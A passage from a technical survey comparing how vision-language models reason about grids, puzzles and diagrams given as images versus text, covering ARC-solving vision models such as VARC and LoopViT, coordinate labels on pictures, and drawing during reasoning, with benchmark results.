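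Both versions were images and passed through the same encoder, so the experiment does not compare image input with text input. It does show that the encoder can preserve positions on a grid of this size, because Claude and ChatGPT recovered most of them from the characters. Levental suggests that the models behave as if they have a separate, more exact way of handling text in images.

Part of the gap could also come from how the two versions show empty cells. The text marks each one with a dot, so a reader can count symbols along a row, while the image leaves blank areas between black squares, where the reader has to estimate how many cells would fit. Grid lines should help with this, but in a test with Claude they raised F1 only from 29.6% to 32.6%, which supports Levental's explanation.

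In another test on three of the grids, Levental printed a 1 in each black square and a 0 in each white one. Claude scored 79.6%, Gemini 85.7% and ChatGPT 51.1%. Levental describes ChatGPT's score as a decline, but the paper's table gives it about 39% for squares without digits. Levental ran each condition only once per model, through the companies' websites, so small differences mean little. The gap of 34 to 54 points between characters and squares is too large to dismiss for that reason.

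### Shorter reasoning on images

Sometimes a model reads an image correctly but writes out less working before it answers. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) turned text problems into images of the text, so both versions contained the same facts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with text and 30.7% with images. Its answers averaged 617 characters with text and 32 with images, so with images it mostly stated a result without any working.

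To test whether misreading caused the 63-point loss, Sun and colleagues had the model transcribe the text in the image, then gave it the transcript as a new text problem. It scored 94.8%, so any misreading was evidently too minor to explain the loss.

Prompt layout alone could have a similar effect. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on GSM8K when the image contained both the instruction and the problem, but 4.5% when the instruction was given as separate text. The problem was in the image both times, so a failure to read it is unlikely to explain the drop.

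Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on its own correct solutions to text problems, each paired with an image of the problem. With the visual encoder frozen, the model's score on image input rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, which shows that the encoder's vectors already contained enough information to read and solve the problems. Training only the encoder raised the score to 85.3%, so here too, training either the encoder or the rest of the model worked.

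The effect varies between models and materials. On GSM8K, GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B did as well with images as with text. On questions about scientific articles, GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with images of the pages and 51.9% with text. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen many such pages in training. But the images showed only the relevant pages of each article, and if the text was longer, the answers were harder to find in it. A check for equal content should look for such differences.

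### Reading correctly and still answering worse

Short answers cannot explain the whole gap. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, ran a similar experiment with MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, but every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B then wrote about as much for images as for text, 985 tokens on average compared with 949. It still did a little worse with images. The table compares its scores in the two studies, in per cent:

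| Study and problems | Text | Model's own copy of the text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.8 | 30.7 |
| Lau and colleagues, MATH-500 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

Lau and colleagues split the gap into a part due to reading and a part that remains:

$$\mathrm{acc}^{t}-\mathrm{acc}^{v}=(\mathrm{acc}^{t}-\mathrm{acc}^{ext})+(\mathrm{acc}^{ext}-\mathrm{acc}^{v})$$

Here $t$ is the original text, $v$ is the image, and $ext$ is the text the model extracted from the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MATH-500, the total gap of 4.7 points consists of −0.9 for reading and 5.5 for the rest. Lau and colleagues call the second part a "reasoning-access gap", meaning the model takes in the content of the image but does not reason with it as well as it could.

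They also report that 92% of the model's wrong answers from images came with a correct copy of the problem. This is weaker evidence than the scores in the table. The model copied 97% of all the problems correctly and got about a quarter of them wrong even from the original text, so most of its errors would have come with a correct copy in any case.

When Qwen3-VL-8B received the image and the complete text together, it scored 73.1%, still below its score with text alone. The model had all the information in this test, so the image seems to have made its reasoning slightly worse.

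Larger and newer models also scored lower with images than with text. On difficult science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% with text and 77.8% with images, and Gemma 4 31B scored 76.1% and 66.0%.

Lau and colleagues' remedy, TIGER, finds problems that a model solves from text but not from an image, then trains the model on the images with reinforcement learning. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the MATH-500 images from 70.9% to 82.4%. Training on the same problems as text raised it to 79.3%, so most of the gain came from more training in mathematics. Training with images had a clearer advantage on MathVerse, a benchmark of problems with diagrams. It raised the score there from 54.5% to 65.8%, while training with text raised it to 57.5%.

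In another test, the original model used the trained model's image vectors and scored 75.2% instead of 70.9%. The language model was the same in both cases, so the training had made the vectors easier for it to reason with.

One possible reason for poor access is that the language model uses the image too late. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from a small study of PaliGemma-3B, a vision-language model with 18 layers. The researchers replaced the model's internal image vectors in the last layers with those from early layers. This hardly changed the output, whereas doing the same with the text vectors changed it drastically. They conclude that the image vectors stay much the same until the final layers, where the model combines them with the text. But the output would also stay the same if the model had already taken what it needed from the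 image, so this test does not settle when the image matters.

Models can usually read printed text in an image, and any loss in performance is mostly in reasoning. With grids and unlabelled squares, they often fail to locate things. Someone testing a new system can tell these cases apart by asking the model to copy out what it sees. If the copy is correct, asking for step-by-step reasoning or a second pass over the copied text may be enough. If the copy is wrong, the system needs a clearer image, a better model or a separate program to extract the contents.

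### What still fails in late 2026

The best current models rarely fail at simple visual questions, and most of their remaining failures come from misreading the image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four similar questions. About 58% of the questions include an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and in every group they got at least one question right within four tries.

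Even the most reliable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries in only 92.4% of groups. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7%. A single run of a paired comparison can mislead, because a model that fails with the image once may succeed on the next run. It's worth running the text and image versions several times each before attributing a failure to the image.

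Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Many were near misses, and more than half of the counting errors were off by one. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, often caused errors.

A language model assigned these causes, and a second model classed 72% of the errors as perception errors. The share also depends on the mix of questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The questions have no text versions, so the share can't show how much worse models do when a question is given as an image instead of text. It does agree with the scores, since the nine best models were fully consistent on 83% to 97% of the groups without images and on 64% to 89% of those with images.

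Extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with other tasks. Averaged over the 18 models, higher reasoning effort raised the share of groups answered with full consistency by 28.5 percentage points for questions with strict constraints, such as a required format. The increase was only 1.9 points for counting objects in images and 2.0 points for following arrows and pointers. Gemini 4 Carbon improved from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

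When no text version of a problem exists, changing the reasoning effort is an easy extra way to look for the failing stage. On MazeBench, GPT-5.5's score rose sharply with only a little reasoning, so it could evidently read most of the mazes. If more reasoning leaves the errors unchanged, a misread image is the more likely cause. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of the questions right with one try and 97.9% with four, so asking again would correct almost none of its few remaining errors.

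## What built-in visual assumptions add

Large vision-language models are poorly suited to measuring how much a built-in assumption about space helps, because they have already learned so much from text and images. With a small model trained from scratch, researchers can add one assumption at a time and see how the score changes. The best evidence of this kind comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019.

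Each puzzle typically shows two to four pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, all the red shapes may move up until they touch a blue one. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right, though the solver usually gets two attempts. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles that often combine several rules, and ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover.

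### What happens to a column in text

A grid of numbers, one for each colour, can go into a prompt as text or onto a screen as a picture. Here is a grid with a vertical bar:

```
00000
00300
00300
00300
00000
```

A language model receives a vertical bar in a 5×5 grid as `00000/00300/00300/00300/00000`, where each slash stands for a line break. The bar's cells are six characters apart. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees changes the text to `00000/00000/03330/00000/00000`, which puts the same three cells side by side. The gap between vertical neighbours depends on the grid's width and reaches 31 characters in the widest ARC grids, so a model can't learn a single offset that always means "the cell below".

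Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, measured how much this mattered to GPT-4. Their results are history, but few later studies isolate the effect so clearly. They took three types of puzzle with horizontal or vertical objects and made a turned version of each. They also tried replacing the grid with a list of objects and their attributes, which they got from ARGA, a program that solves ARC puzzles by search. GPT-4 solved the following numbers of puzzles out of 50:

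| Type | Text grid, horizontal | Text grid, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

Turning the puzzles made them almost impossible for GPT-4 to solve from text grids, but using object lists removed most of the difference between turned and unturned puzzles. On a separate set of 50 easy ARC puzzles, GPT-4 solved 13 from text grids and 23 from object lists. Its reasoning was correct for 20 of the 23 puzzles it solved from object lists, compared with 3 of the 13 it solved from text grids.

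The gain on those 50 puzzles probably overstates how much object lists help. Xu and colleagues chose puzzles that ARGA could already solve, and for each one they grouped the cells in the way ARGA rated best for finding the solution. The list may therefore have contained a hint about the rule. On all 400 training puzzles, GPT-4 went from solving 81 to solving 97, a gain of only four percentage points.

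Xu and colleagues also made 1D-ARC, a set of puzzles that each have a single row of cells, so writing them as text doesn't separate neighboring cells. GPT-4 still solved only 12 of 50 puzzles in which a block moves three cells, so the order of the text was not its only problem. With a list of objects, it solved 49, perhaps because it no longer had to count along a row of nearly identical symbols.

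Images did not help at the time, and GPT-4V solved only 2 of the 50 easy puzzles from them. Unsal and Akkus (2025) still found in *EasyARC* that vision-language models scored close to 0% on ARC when they received only images. On simpler puzzles, one of the models they tested, QVQ-72B-Preview, wrote the images out as text and then reasoned about the text.

### How VARC turns a puzzle into an image

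Vision ARC (VARC), the system presented in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025), uses no language. It is a small vision transformer, the type of network that many visual encoders use. It takes one grid as an image and predicts the colour of every output pixel.

VARC first enlarges the grid by a random whole-number factor and places it at a random position on a canvas of 64 × 64 pixels, where all of it fits. An eleventh colour fills the background. A 3 × 3 grid enlarged by a factor of four covers 12 × 12 pixels and has 53 × 53, or 2,809, possible positions. During training, the same puzzle can thus appear in thousands of places and at several sizes, always with the same rule. This teaches the network that neither position nor size affects the rule.

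Next, the network cuts the canvas into 1,024 patches of 2 × 2 pixels. If each patch were a single cell, there would be only ten different patches, one per colour. Four pixels in ten colours allow 10,000 combinations, and this variety makes the network less likely to memorize its training puzzles. Each patch also groups neighbouring pixels from two rows, which a line of text does not do.

The network then needs the position of each patch. A one-dimensional position code numbers the patches in reading order. VARC uses two-dimensional codes, in which half of the numbers give the horizontal position and half give the vertical position. Two patches in the same column therefore share part of their code.

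Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns from the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and about 1,000 extra computer-generated pairs for each. All the puzzles share one network, but each has its own task token, a learned vector that indicates which rule to apply. In the second stage, called test-time training, the network gets a new puzzle and trains on its two to four example pairs for about 70 seconds on one GPU. For more data, it also trains on copies of the examples with flipped or rotated grids and exchanged colours. Each kind of copy has a separate task token, because a rule such as "everything falls down" becomes a different rule when the grid is turned.

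Finally, VARC solves the new grid 510 times in different positions, sizes and variants, and submits the two most frequent answers. When only one answer was allowed, voting raised the share of puzzles solved from 35.9% with a single view to 49.8%.

VARC solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with two attempts at each. It has 18 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while DeepSeek R1, which scored 15.8%, has 671 billion. Combining VARC with a convolutional network, and running test-time training four times for each model, raised the score to 60.4%, close to the human average of 60.2%.

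### Which assumptions mattered

Hu and colleagues started from a version without these visual features and added them one after another:

| Version | Correct, % | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional position codes, one cell per patch | 26.8 | |
| With two-dimensional position codes | 43.0 | 16.2 |
| With patches of 2 × 2 pixels | 45.4 | 2.4 |
| With free shifts on the canvas | 48.3 | 2.9 |
| With random scaling | 54.5 | 6.2 |

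Together, the visual assumptions doubled the score. Scaling helped more than shifting. Hu and colleagues explain that a vision transformer already treats shifted patterns somewhat alike, because it processes every patch with the same weights, but has no similar mechanism for patterns of different sizes.

Only part of the 16.2-point gain came from the second dimension, because the same step also replaced absolute position codes, which number the places on the canvas, with relative ones, which give the distance between two patches. When Hu and colleagues put one-dimensional relative codes into the finished model, it lost only 3.5 points. The loss was probably small because the canvas always has the same width. The patch directly below another is always 32 places later, so the network can learn this offset even from a one-dimensional code. When grids of different widths are written as text,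 the offset changes with the width.

Training data mattered about as much as the visual assumptions. In one experiment, VARC scored 54.0% with all of the computer-generated pairs and 31.5% without them. It scored 26.4% when it skipped the first stage of training and learned only from the examples of each new puzzle.

Stronger built-in assumptions did not produce better results either. Hu and colleagues also tried U-Nets, which are convolutional networks. These compute each output from a small neighbourhood, so they build in locality more firmly than a transformer does. The U-Net with 17 million parameters scored 47.5%, seven points below the transformer of about the same size.

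### When treating shifted patterns alike is a mistake

An assumption helps only if it is true of the task. A convolutional network applies the same small filter everywhere, so if the input shifts, the output shifts with it. Apart from effects at the edges, a convolution $f$ and a shift $T$ satisfy:

$$f(Tx)=T f(x)$$

That is useful for recognizing a shape wherever it appears, but it can be a problem when the task is to report the column of a single dot. Moving the dot moves the filter's responses without changing their values. If the network then adds up the responses, as many do before giving an answer, it loses the dot's position because the total is the same for every column.

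In 2018, Liu, Lehman and colleagues described this problem in *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution*. Their remedy, CoordConv, gives the network two extra input channels that contain the row number and column number of every pixel. A single row of six cells shows why this works:

| Column $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
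| $\max(0,\,10x+c-10)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The formula in the last row is the same for every cell, as a convolution requires, but it now gives the column number at the dot and 0 everywhere else. The sum is therefore 4, the correct column.

In one test, a network received a pair of coordinates and had to colour the pixel at that position. Ordinary convolutional networks learned this surprisingly badly. CoordConv, which adds channels containing each pixel's coordinates, generalized perfectly and trained 150 times faster with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters. A network can learn to ignore these channels when position doesn't matter, so it can keep the advantages of convolution.

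VARC mostly avoids the problem because it shifts the whole grid together. A dot in the grid's third column stays there, and the background colour shows where the grid begins. The two-dimensional position codes then serve much the same purpose as CoordConv's channels. Visual encoders in current vision-language models generally have position codes too, so the row and column errors described in the previous section are unlikely to come from a missing coordinate channel.

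Other assumptions can be wrong in the same way. Swapping two colours preserves most ARC rules, but not a rule that gives one colour a special role. In *TraceViT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore checked each puzzle by hand to see whether recolouring their extra training examples would change the rule.

### Small models that repeat their steps

VARC's closest rivals were the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), two small models that also train from scratch on ARC but receive the grid as a row of tokens. Both apply the same layers repeatedly to refine their answers, which VARC does not. A larger version of VARC beat TRM by about ten points, but the smallest version, with 6 million parameters, scored 44.4% against 44.6% for TRM, which has 7 million. At similar size, VARC's visual assumptions helped about as much as TRM's repeated refinement.

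Later models have both. Shu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopViT*, kept VARC's canvas and patches but replaced its stack of different layers with a smaller block that the model applies repeatedly. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved with two attempts:

| Model | Input | Repeats its layers | Parameters, millions | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | row of tokens | yes | 27 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
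| TRM | row of tokens | yes | 7 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| VARC | image | no | 18 | 54.5 | 8.3 |
| LoopViT, small | image | yes | 3.8 | 60.1 | 10.0 |
| LoopViT, large | image | yes | 18 | 65.8 | 14.2 |
| TraceViT, large | image | yes | 18 | 67.8 | 24.3 |
| LoopSight, small | image | yes | 4.3 | 67.4 | 13.2 |

The small LoopViT and TRM make a better comparison, because both repeat their layers. LoopViT scored 15.5 points higher with about half the parameters. But in training, TRM is corrected after every repetition and LoopViT only at the end, so visual input may not account for the whole difference.

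Shu and colleagues also tested one visual assumption separately. Each repetition in LoopViT combines attention, which connects distant parts of the grid, with a convolution over 3 × 3 patches, which updates each patch directly from its neighbours. Versions with the convolution outperformed those without it at every depth they tried. Local updates suit rules such as extending a line or filling a region, where the model can work outwards one step at a time.

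TraceViT adds to LoopViT training on the intermediate steps of solutions and extra memory, which holds a summary of the example pairs and a division of the grid into object-like groups. GPT-5.5 helped produce the steps by rewriting the programs that generate training puzzles. In an 11-million-parameter version, the memory raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 from 62.3% to 63.9%, and adding the intermediate steps raised it to 65.5%. The steps alone lowered it slightly, to 61.6%. Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of the memory only together, so the effect of the grouping is unknown, though it may well help a visual model as it helped GPT-4.

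TraceViT's lead over VARC on ARC-AGI-2 is hard to interpret because the version of TraceViT tested there was trained on a large set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Hu and colleagues trained VARC only on ARC-AGI-1 and the examples in each test puzzle.

Too many repetitions can also lower accuracy. *LoopSight* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the small LoopViT was most accurate after 12 repetitions and then began to spoil answers it had already got right. The paper's own model keeps its current answer in a separate memory, which later repetitions can change less and less. The largest version solved 69.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% of ARC-AGI-2.

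Adding language to VARC during training has made little difference so far. *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (Ye, Wang and Wang, 2026) trained it to match its image features to written descriptions of the rules. The score rose by 0.87 points (about three puzzles) with one attempt and fell by 0.26 points (about one puzzle) with two.

### Large models overtake them

When VARC appeared in late 2025, it could compete with many large language models that read the grids as text. Hu and colleagues cite a score of 44.0% for GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-1 and 66.7% for Grok 4. A year later, the comparison is one-sided. ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the foundation that runs the benchmarks, lists these scores for November 2026:

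| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was especially fast. In December 2025, the best commercial model scored 37.6% and the winner of the foundation's open competition scored 24%, according to ARC Prize (2025). In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. The small visual models are far behind on these puzzles, though they use only a tiny fraction of the parameters.

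ARC Prize's list of record runs gives only the scores, not whether the models received text or images. The ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 runs more likely used text, because language models have usually received the puzzles that way. The input format for the ARC-AGI-3 runs is less clear. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report on the first model to come close to a perfect score, describes the test conditions in detail but doesn't specify in what form the model received the game boards.

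The report shows that GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, such as `P=(24,20), empty, facing west` for the player's position, load and direction. In a separate test with a code tool, it wrote programs to read the board, search for routes and check its predictions against the game. So even if the boards arrived as pictures, the model worked from a symbolic description it had written itself.

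Entrants in the open competition for ARC-AGI-3 tried both text and image input. The leading entry in June 2026, by Tufa Labs, turned the game state into variables in a Python program (ARC Prize, 2026). According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the entry also gave its model the board as both characters and an image, while the second and third entries showed annotated screenshots to Gemma-4-31B. These systems differ in too many other ways to tell from their ranking which input works better.

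*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines success on ARC-AGI-3, and that most wasted moves come from passing on the raw board without first identifying its parts. The Decoder had concluded the opposite in March 2026, when all leading models scored below 1%. With software written by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, which suggested that perception was not the obstacle. That argument is weak if the software handled some of the perception, because its help would not have carried over to a new game.

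GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory is another cause of failure. At its highest reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes, and 98.6% when the test also preserved its internal reasoning and condensed long histories. ARC Prize describes no change in how the boards were shown, so most of this model's remaining failures under the first condition evidently had little to do with perception.

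We therefore can't tell from the record scores whether text or images are better for ARC, and nobody has published a matched comparison for these runs. The scores do show that a model can solve nearly all the puzzles without a design built around coloured grids. VARC needed its visual assumptions because it had only a few hundred puzzles to learn from. A large model has had far more opportunity to learn how rows, columns and objects behave, whether it receives the grid as text or as an image.

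## Combining text with pictures, and drawing while reasoning

A system can give the model both the picture and the text, print labels on the picture, let the model draw while it works, or pass vectors from a vision-language model directly to a text-only one. All four methods have raised accuracy in some tests, but the first three have also lowered it in others.

### Images for finding the rule, text for applying it

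The simplest way to combine text with pictures is to put the image and its description in the same prompt. In 2024, this helped GPT-4o on Wang and colleagues' nine tasks, and SpatialEval also showed a gain from using both inputs. But the model must then choose which input to rely on at each step.

*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that solves ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in two steps. A vision-language model first sees the example grids as coloured pictures and writes down the rule in a sentence. The same model then receives the rule, along with the example grids and the new grid as lists of numbers, and writes out the answer cell by cell. VARC, by contrast, treats the whole puzzle as an image.

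When GPT-4o was given one puzzle as lists of numbers, it concluded that the rule was to pick the most frequent number. When it was given the same puzzle as pictures, it found the correct rule, which was to keep the large connected blocks of colour.

To find out where the pictures helped, Zhang and colleagues changed the input to one step at a time. The models solved the following percentages of 400 puzzles with one attempt at each:

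| Rule found from | Rule applied to | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no separate step | text | 8.25 | 35.0 | 42.25 |
| text | text | 10.5 | 35.25 | 42.5 |
| pictures | text | 13.5 | 38.75 | 45.5 |
| pictures | pictures | 6.25 | 23.75 | 25.0 |

Models solved 12 to 14 more puzzles (a gain of 3 to 3.5 points) when they found the rule from pictures instead of text, but their scores fell by 7 to 21 points when they applied the rule to pictures instead of text. Zhang and colleagues saw models confuse a cell's value with that of a nearby cell, especially in large grids.

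The gain is small enough that chance could explain part of it. Elsewhere the paper gives o4-mini's text-only score as 40.5% instead of 42.25%, which suggests that scores can shift by a point or two between runs. But all three models gained a similar amount.

Pictures can also be used to check an answer. After the model answers in text, a program draws the predicted grid, and the model compares it with pictures of the examples. If the pattern looks wrong, the model tries again in text, for up to three rounds. Checking with pictures raised GPT-4o's score from 8.25% to 12.0%, while checking in text raised it only to 8.75%. o4-mini scored 44.75% when checking with pictures and 43.25% when checking in text. It reached 46.75% when it also used pictures to find the rule.

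The best models of late 2026 solve almost all of these puzzles anyway, so the method matters more for weaker models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, one to find rules from pictures and one to apply them in text, and together they solved 13.25% of the puzzles. A single text-only model fine-tuned on the same puzzles solved 9.75%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures, because the two-model approach also used an extra model and separate training for each step.

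### When the added picture does harm

A picture can also distract a model that already has complete text. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, found this with Spatial-Gym, a set of puzzles in which the model draws a line along the edges of a grid's cells, from a start point to an exit, without crossing itself. Symbols add conditions. For example, the line must separate stones of different colours and touch exactly two sides of a cell that contains two triangles. The model chooses one step at a time from a list of legal moves and receives the current grid as text after each step.

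Qwen3-VL-32B solved 10.2% of 500 puzzles from text alone. When it also received a picture of the puzzle, it solved 2.8%, barely more than the 2.4% that random moves achieve. People solved 98% with the same pictures. Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that the model could not connect the two inputs and had particular trouble indexing the grid. They made this comparison with only one model, but it shows that adding a picture to good text can lower accuracy.

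### Printing labels on the picture

If the difficulty is matching positions, writing the positions on the picture should help. The same group tested this in August 2026. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, used 500 puzzles from SPaRC, the collection behind Spatial-Gym, but asked for the whole path at once as a list of coordinates. They added one aid after another to the picture and left the puzzle itself unchanged. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by four of the seven models:

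| Input | Qwen 3.5 397B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B | GLM 4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 14.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Start and exit marked S and E | 32.6 | 23.0 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| Row and column numbers along the border | 16.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| Both of these aids | 45.8 | 35.0 | 22.4 | 7.6 |
| Coordinates printed in every cell | 47.8 | 40.0 | 25.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, with words instead of symbols | 48.4 | 37.6 | 26.2 | 10.6 |
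| Text without a picture | 38.0 | 33.9 | 16.6 | 8.4 |

For the largest model, marking the start and exit added 18.2 points and numbering the border added 2.4, but doing both added 31.4. This makes sense because a correct answer has to begin with the coordinates of the start and end with those of the exit, so the model must both find the two points and name them. Replacing the symbols with words made little further difference, and two of the four models did slightly worse.

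Averaged over all seven models, 11.8% of the paths drawn from the original picture connected the right two points. When every cell was labeled with its coordinates, about 90% did. Harder puzzles remained difficult, so the labels improved the models' reading of the board more than their planning.

Much of the gain probably comes from models reading text inside the image. The image contains letters, numbers and words, and Levental found that models locate characters far better than plain squares. The labelled picture is in effect partly a text description laid out in two dimensions. It beat the ordinary text version by 10.4 points for the largest model, which suggests the layout also helped, although another text format might have reduced the gap.

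Adding the labels also requires the locations of the cells, the start and the exit, and a program that has these could often write a text description too. For this reason, Kaesberg and colleagues describe the labels as a diagnostic tool and the improvements as "partly by construction". Numbering the border requires only the position and size of the grid, which a user may well know for a game board or a spreadsheet.

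Badly placed additions to a picture can lower a model's score. When the researchers drew grid lines and left an empty margin where the numbers would have gone, Qwen 3.5 397B fell from 14.4% on the original picture to 4.4%. Grid lines without the margin gave 15.8%. The models' start and exit positions were often off by one, so they seem to have counted the margin as part of the board. Claude Opus 4.6 similarly counted the frame of a maze as cells. Rotating the board lowered the largest model's score by 9 points, even with coordinates in every cell.

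The weakest models, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2, stayed below 1% with every version of the picture. Labels made training more effective for a small model. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 1.2% to 5.8% on fully labelled pictures, but only from 0.2% to 0.4% on the originals. With text, its score rose from 10.0% to 12.8%, so text was still the better input.

### Drawing with code

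A model can also make its own pictures, even when the question contains only words. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (Menon, Zemel and Vondrick, 2024) prompted GPT-4o to write a short drawing program, ran the program, and gave the resulting image back to the model. In one example, the model had to name the lowercase letter that is a circle with a line going down from its right side. GPT-4o answered "b" when it reasoned in words, but "q" after drawing the shape and looking at it.

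Drawing helped most where the text had no convenient coordinates. In one test, GPT-4o followed directions on maps of different shapes and had to say what was at the final position. It got these percentages right:

| Shape of the map | Reasoning in words | With a drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagons | 8 | 61 |
| Triangles | 26 | 55 |
| Circle | 25 | 41 |
| Square grid turned by 45 degrees | 51 | 52 |
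| Square grid | 98 | 50 |

On a square grid, the model can add and subtract coordinates, so a drawing gives it an extra chance to make a mistake. On words written in ASCII art, which forms large letters out of keyboard characters, drawing raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 27.2% to 66.4%. But drawing also hurt in one style, where the text already contained the word's ordinary letters with some decoration around them, and accuracy fell from 100% to 42.1%.

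The kind of drawing also mattered. When Menon and colleagues turned the ASCII characters directly into an image, instead of letting the model decide how to draw them, the model recognized only 22.0% of the words. In a related test with digits, Menon and colleagues attributed 75% of the errors to the model misreading drawings that a person could easily have read.

*Visual Sketchpad* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) lets the model draw repeatedly. At each step the model plans a change to the picture, writes code to make it, and looks at the result before continuing. To find an angle in a geometry problem, it might add a line parallel to one of the sides and then use the properties of parallel lines. GPT-4o's score on a set of geometry problems rose from 62.5% to 66.7%. The model received the code for each figure along with the image, so it could add a line in exactly the right place. A user with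 only a scanned figure would first have to recover that code.

The gains were largest for maximum flow, where the model turned a table of connections into a drawn network. GPT-4o rose from 25.0% to 66.3% and GPT-4 Turbo from 32.8% to 96.8%. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the network from that of handling it in code. The gains are also unlikely to hold for current models, because Javadov and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models did much better on such problems from the table than from the drawing. Even in 2024, the method sometimes made results worse. On deciding whether a function is even or odd, which can be done with a line of algebra, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 80.5% to 71.5%.

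### Generated pictures as reasoning steps

Code works well for drawing exact lines but is awkward for editing a photograph. An image generator can edit one from a written request. Unified multimodal models, which can both read and generate images, could in principle draw each stage of a problem as they solve it.

Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, compared three ways of doing this in August 2026. In the first, the model adds a grid with coordinates to the original picture once and then reasons in text. In the second, it redraws the scene after every move. In the third, it draws the solution itself. They used six kinds of puzzle, and the table gives the results of the strongest unified model, Nano Banana 2, on the easy ones, in per cent:

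| Method | Maze | Sokoban | Letters along a path | Matching tiles | Parked cars | Sliding blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 35 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Adding a grid once | 55 | 25 | 50 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Redrawing after every move | 10 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Drawing the solution | 15 | 0 | 45 | 25 | 10 | 10 |

There are only 20 easy puzzles of each kind, so a single puzzle changes the score by five percentage points. Even so, adding a grid once was better than reasoning in text on all six kinds, while redrawing after every move helped on only one. Each redrawn scene has to be accurate enough for the next move, so mistakes accumulate. The grid works much like the coordinate labels on the SPaRC boards, except that the model has to place it without help.

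Earlier tests made step-by-step drawing look better than it was because they ran the model for exactly as many steps as the shortest solution required, which revealed part of the answer. When Zhu and colleagues made the models decide when to stop, Show-o2's score on the parked-cars task fell from 56.6% to 0%.

They also tested what happens when the extra picture is wrong. On easy mazes, the vision-language model Qwen3.6-Plus solved 70% by reasoning in text. Adding an image of random noise lowered this to 60%, and adding a picture of a different maze lowered it to 15%, so a plausible but wrong picture did much more harm than a useless one. A grid drawn by Nano Banana 2 raised the score from 70% to 83%, and a perfectly drawn grid raised it to 100%.

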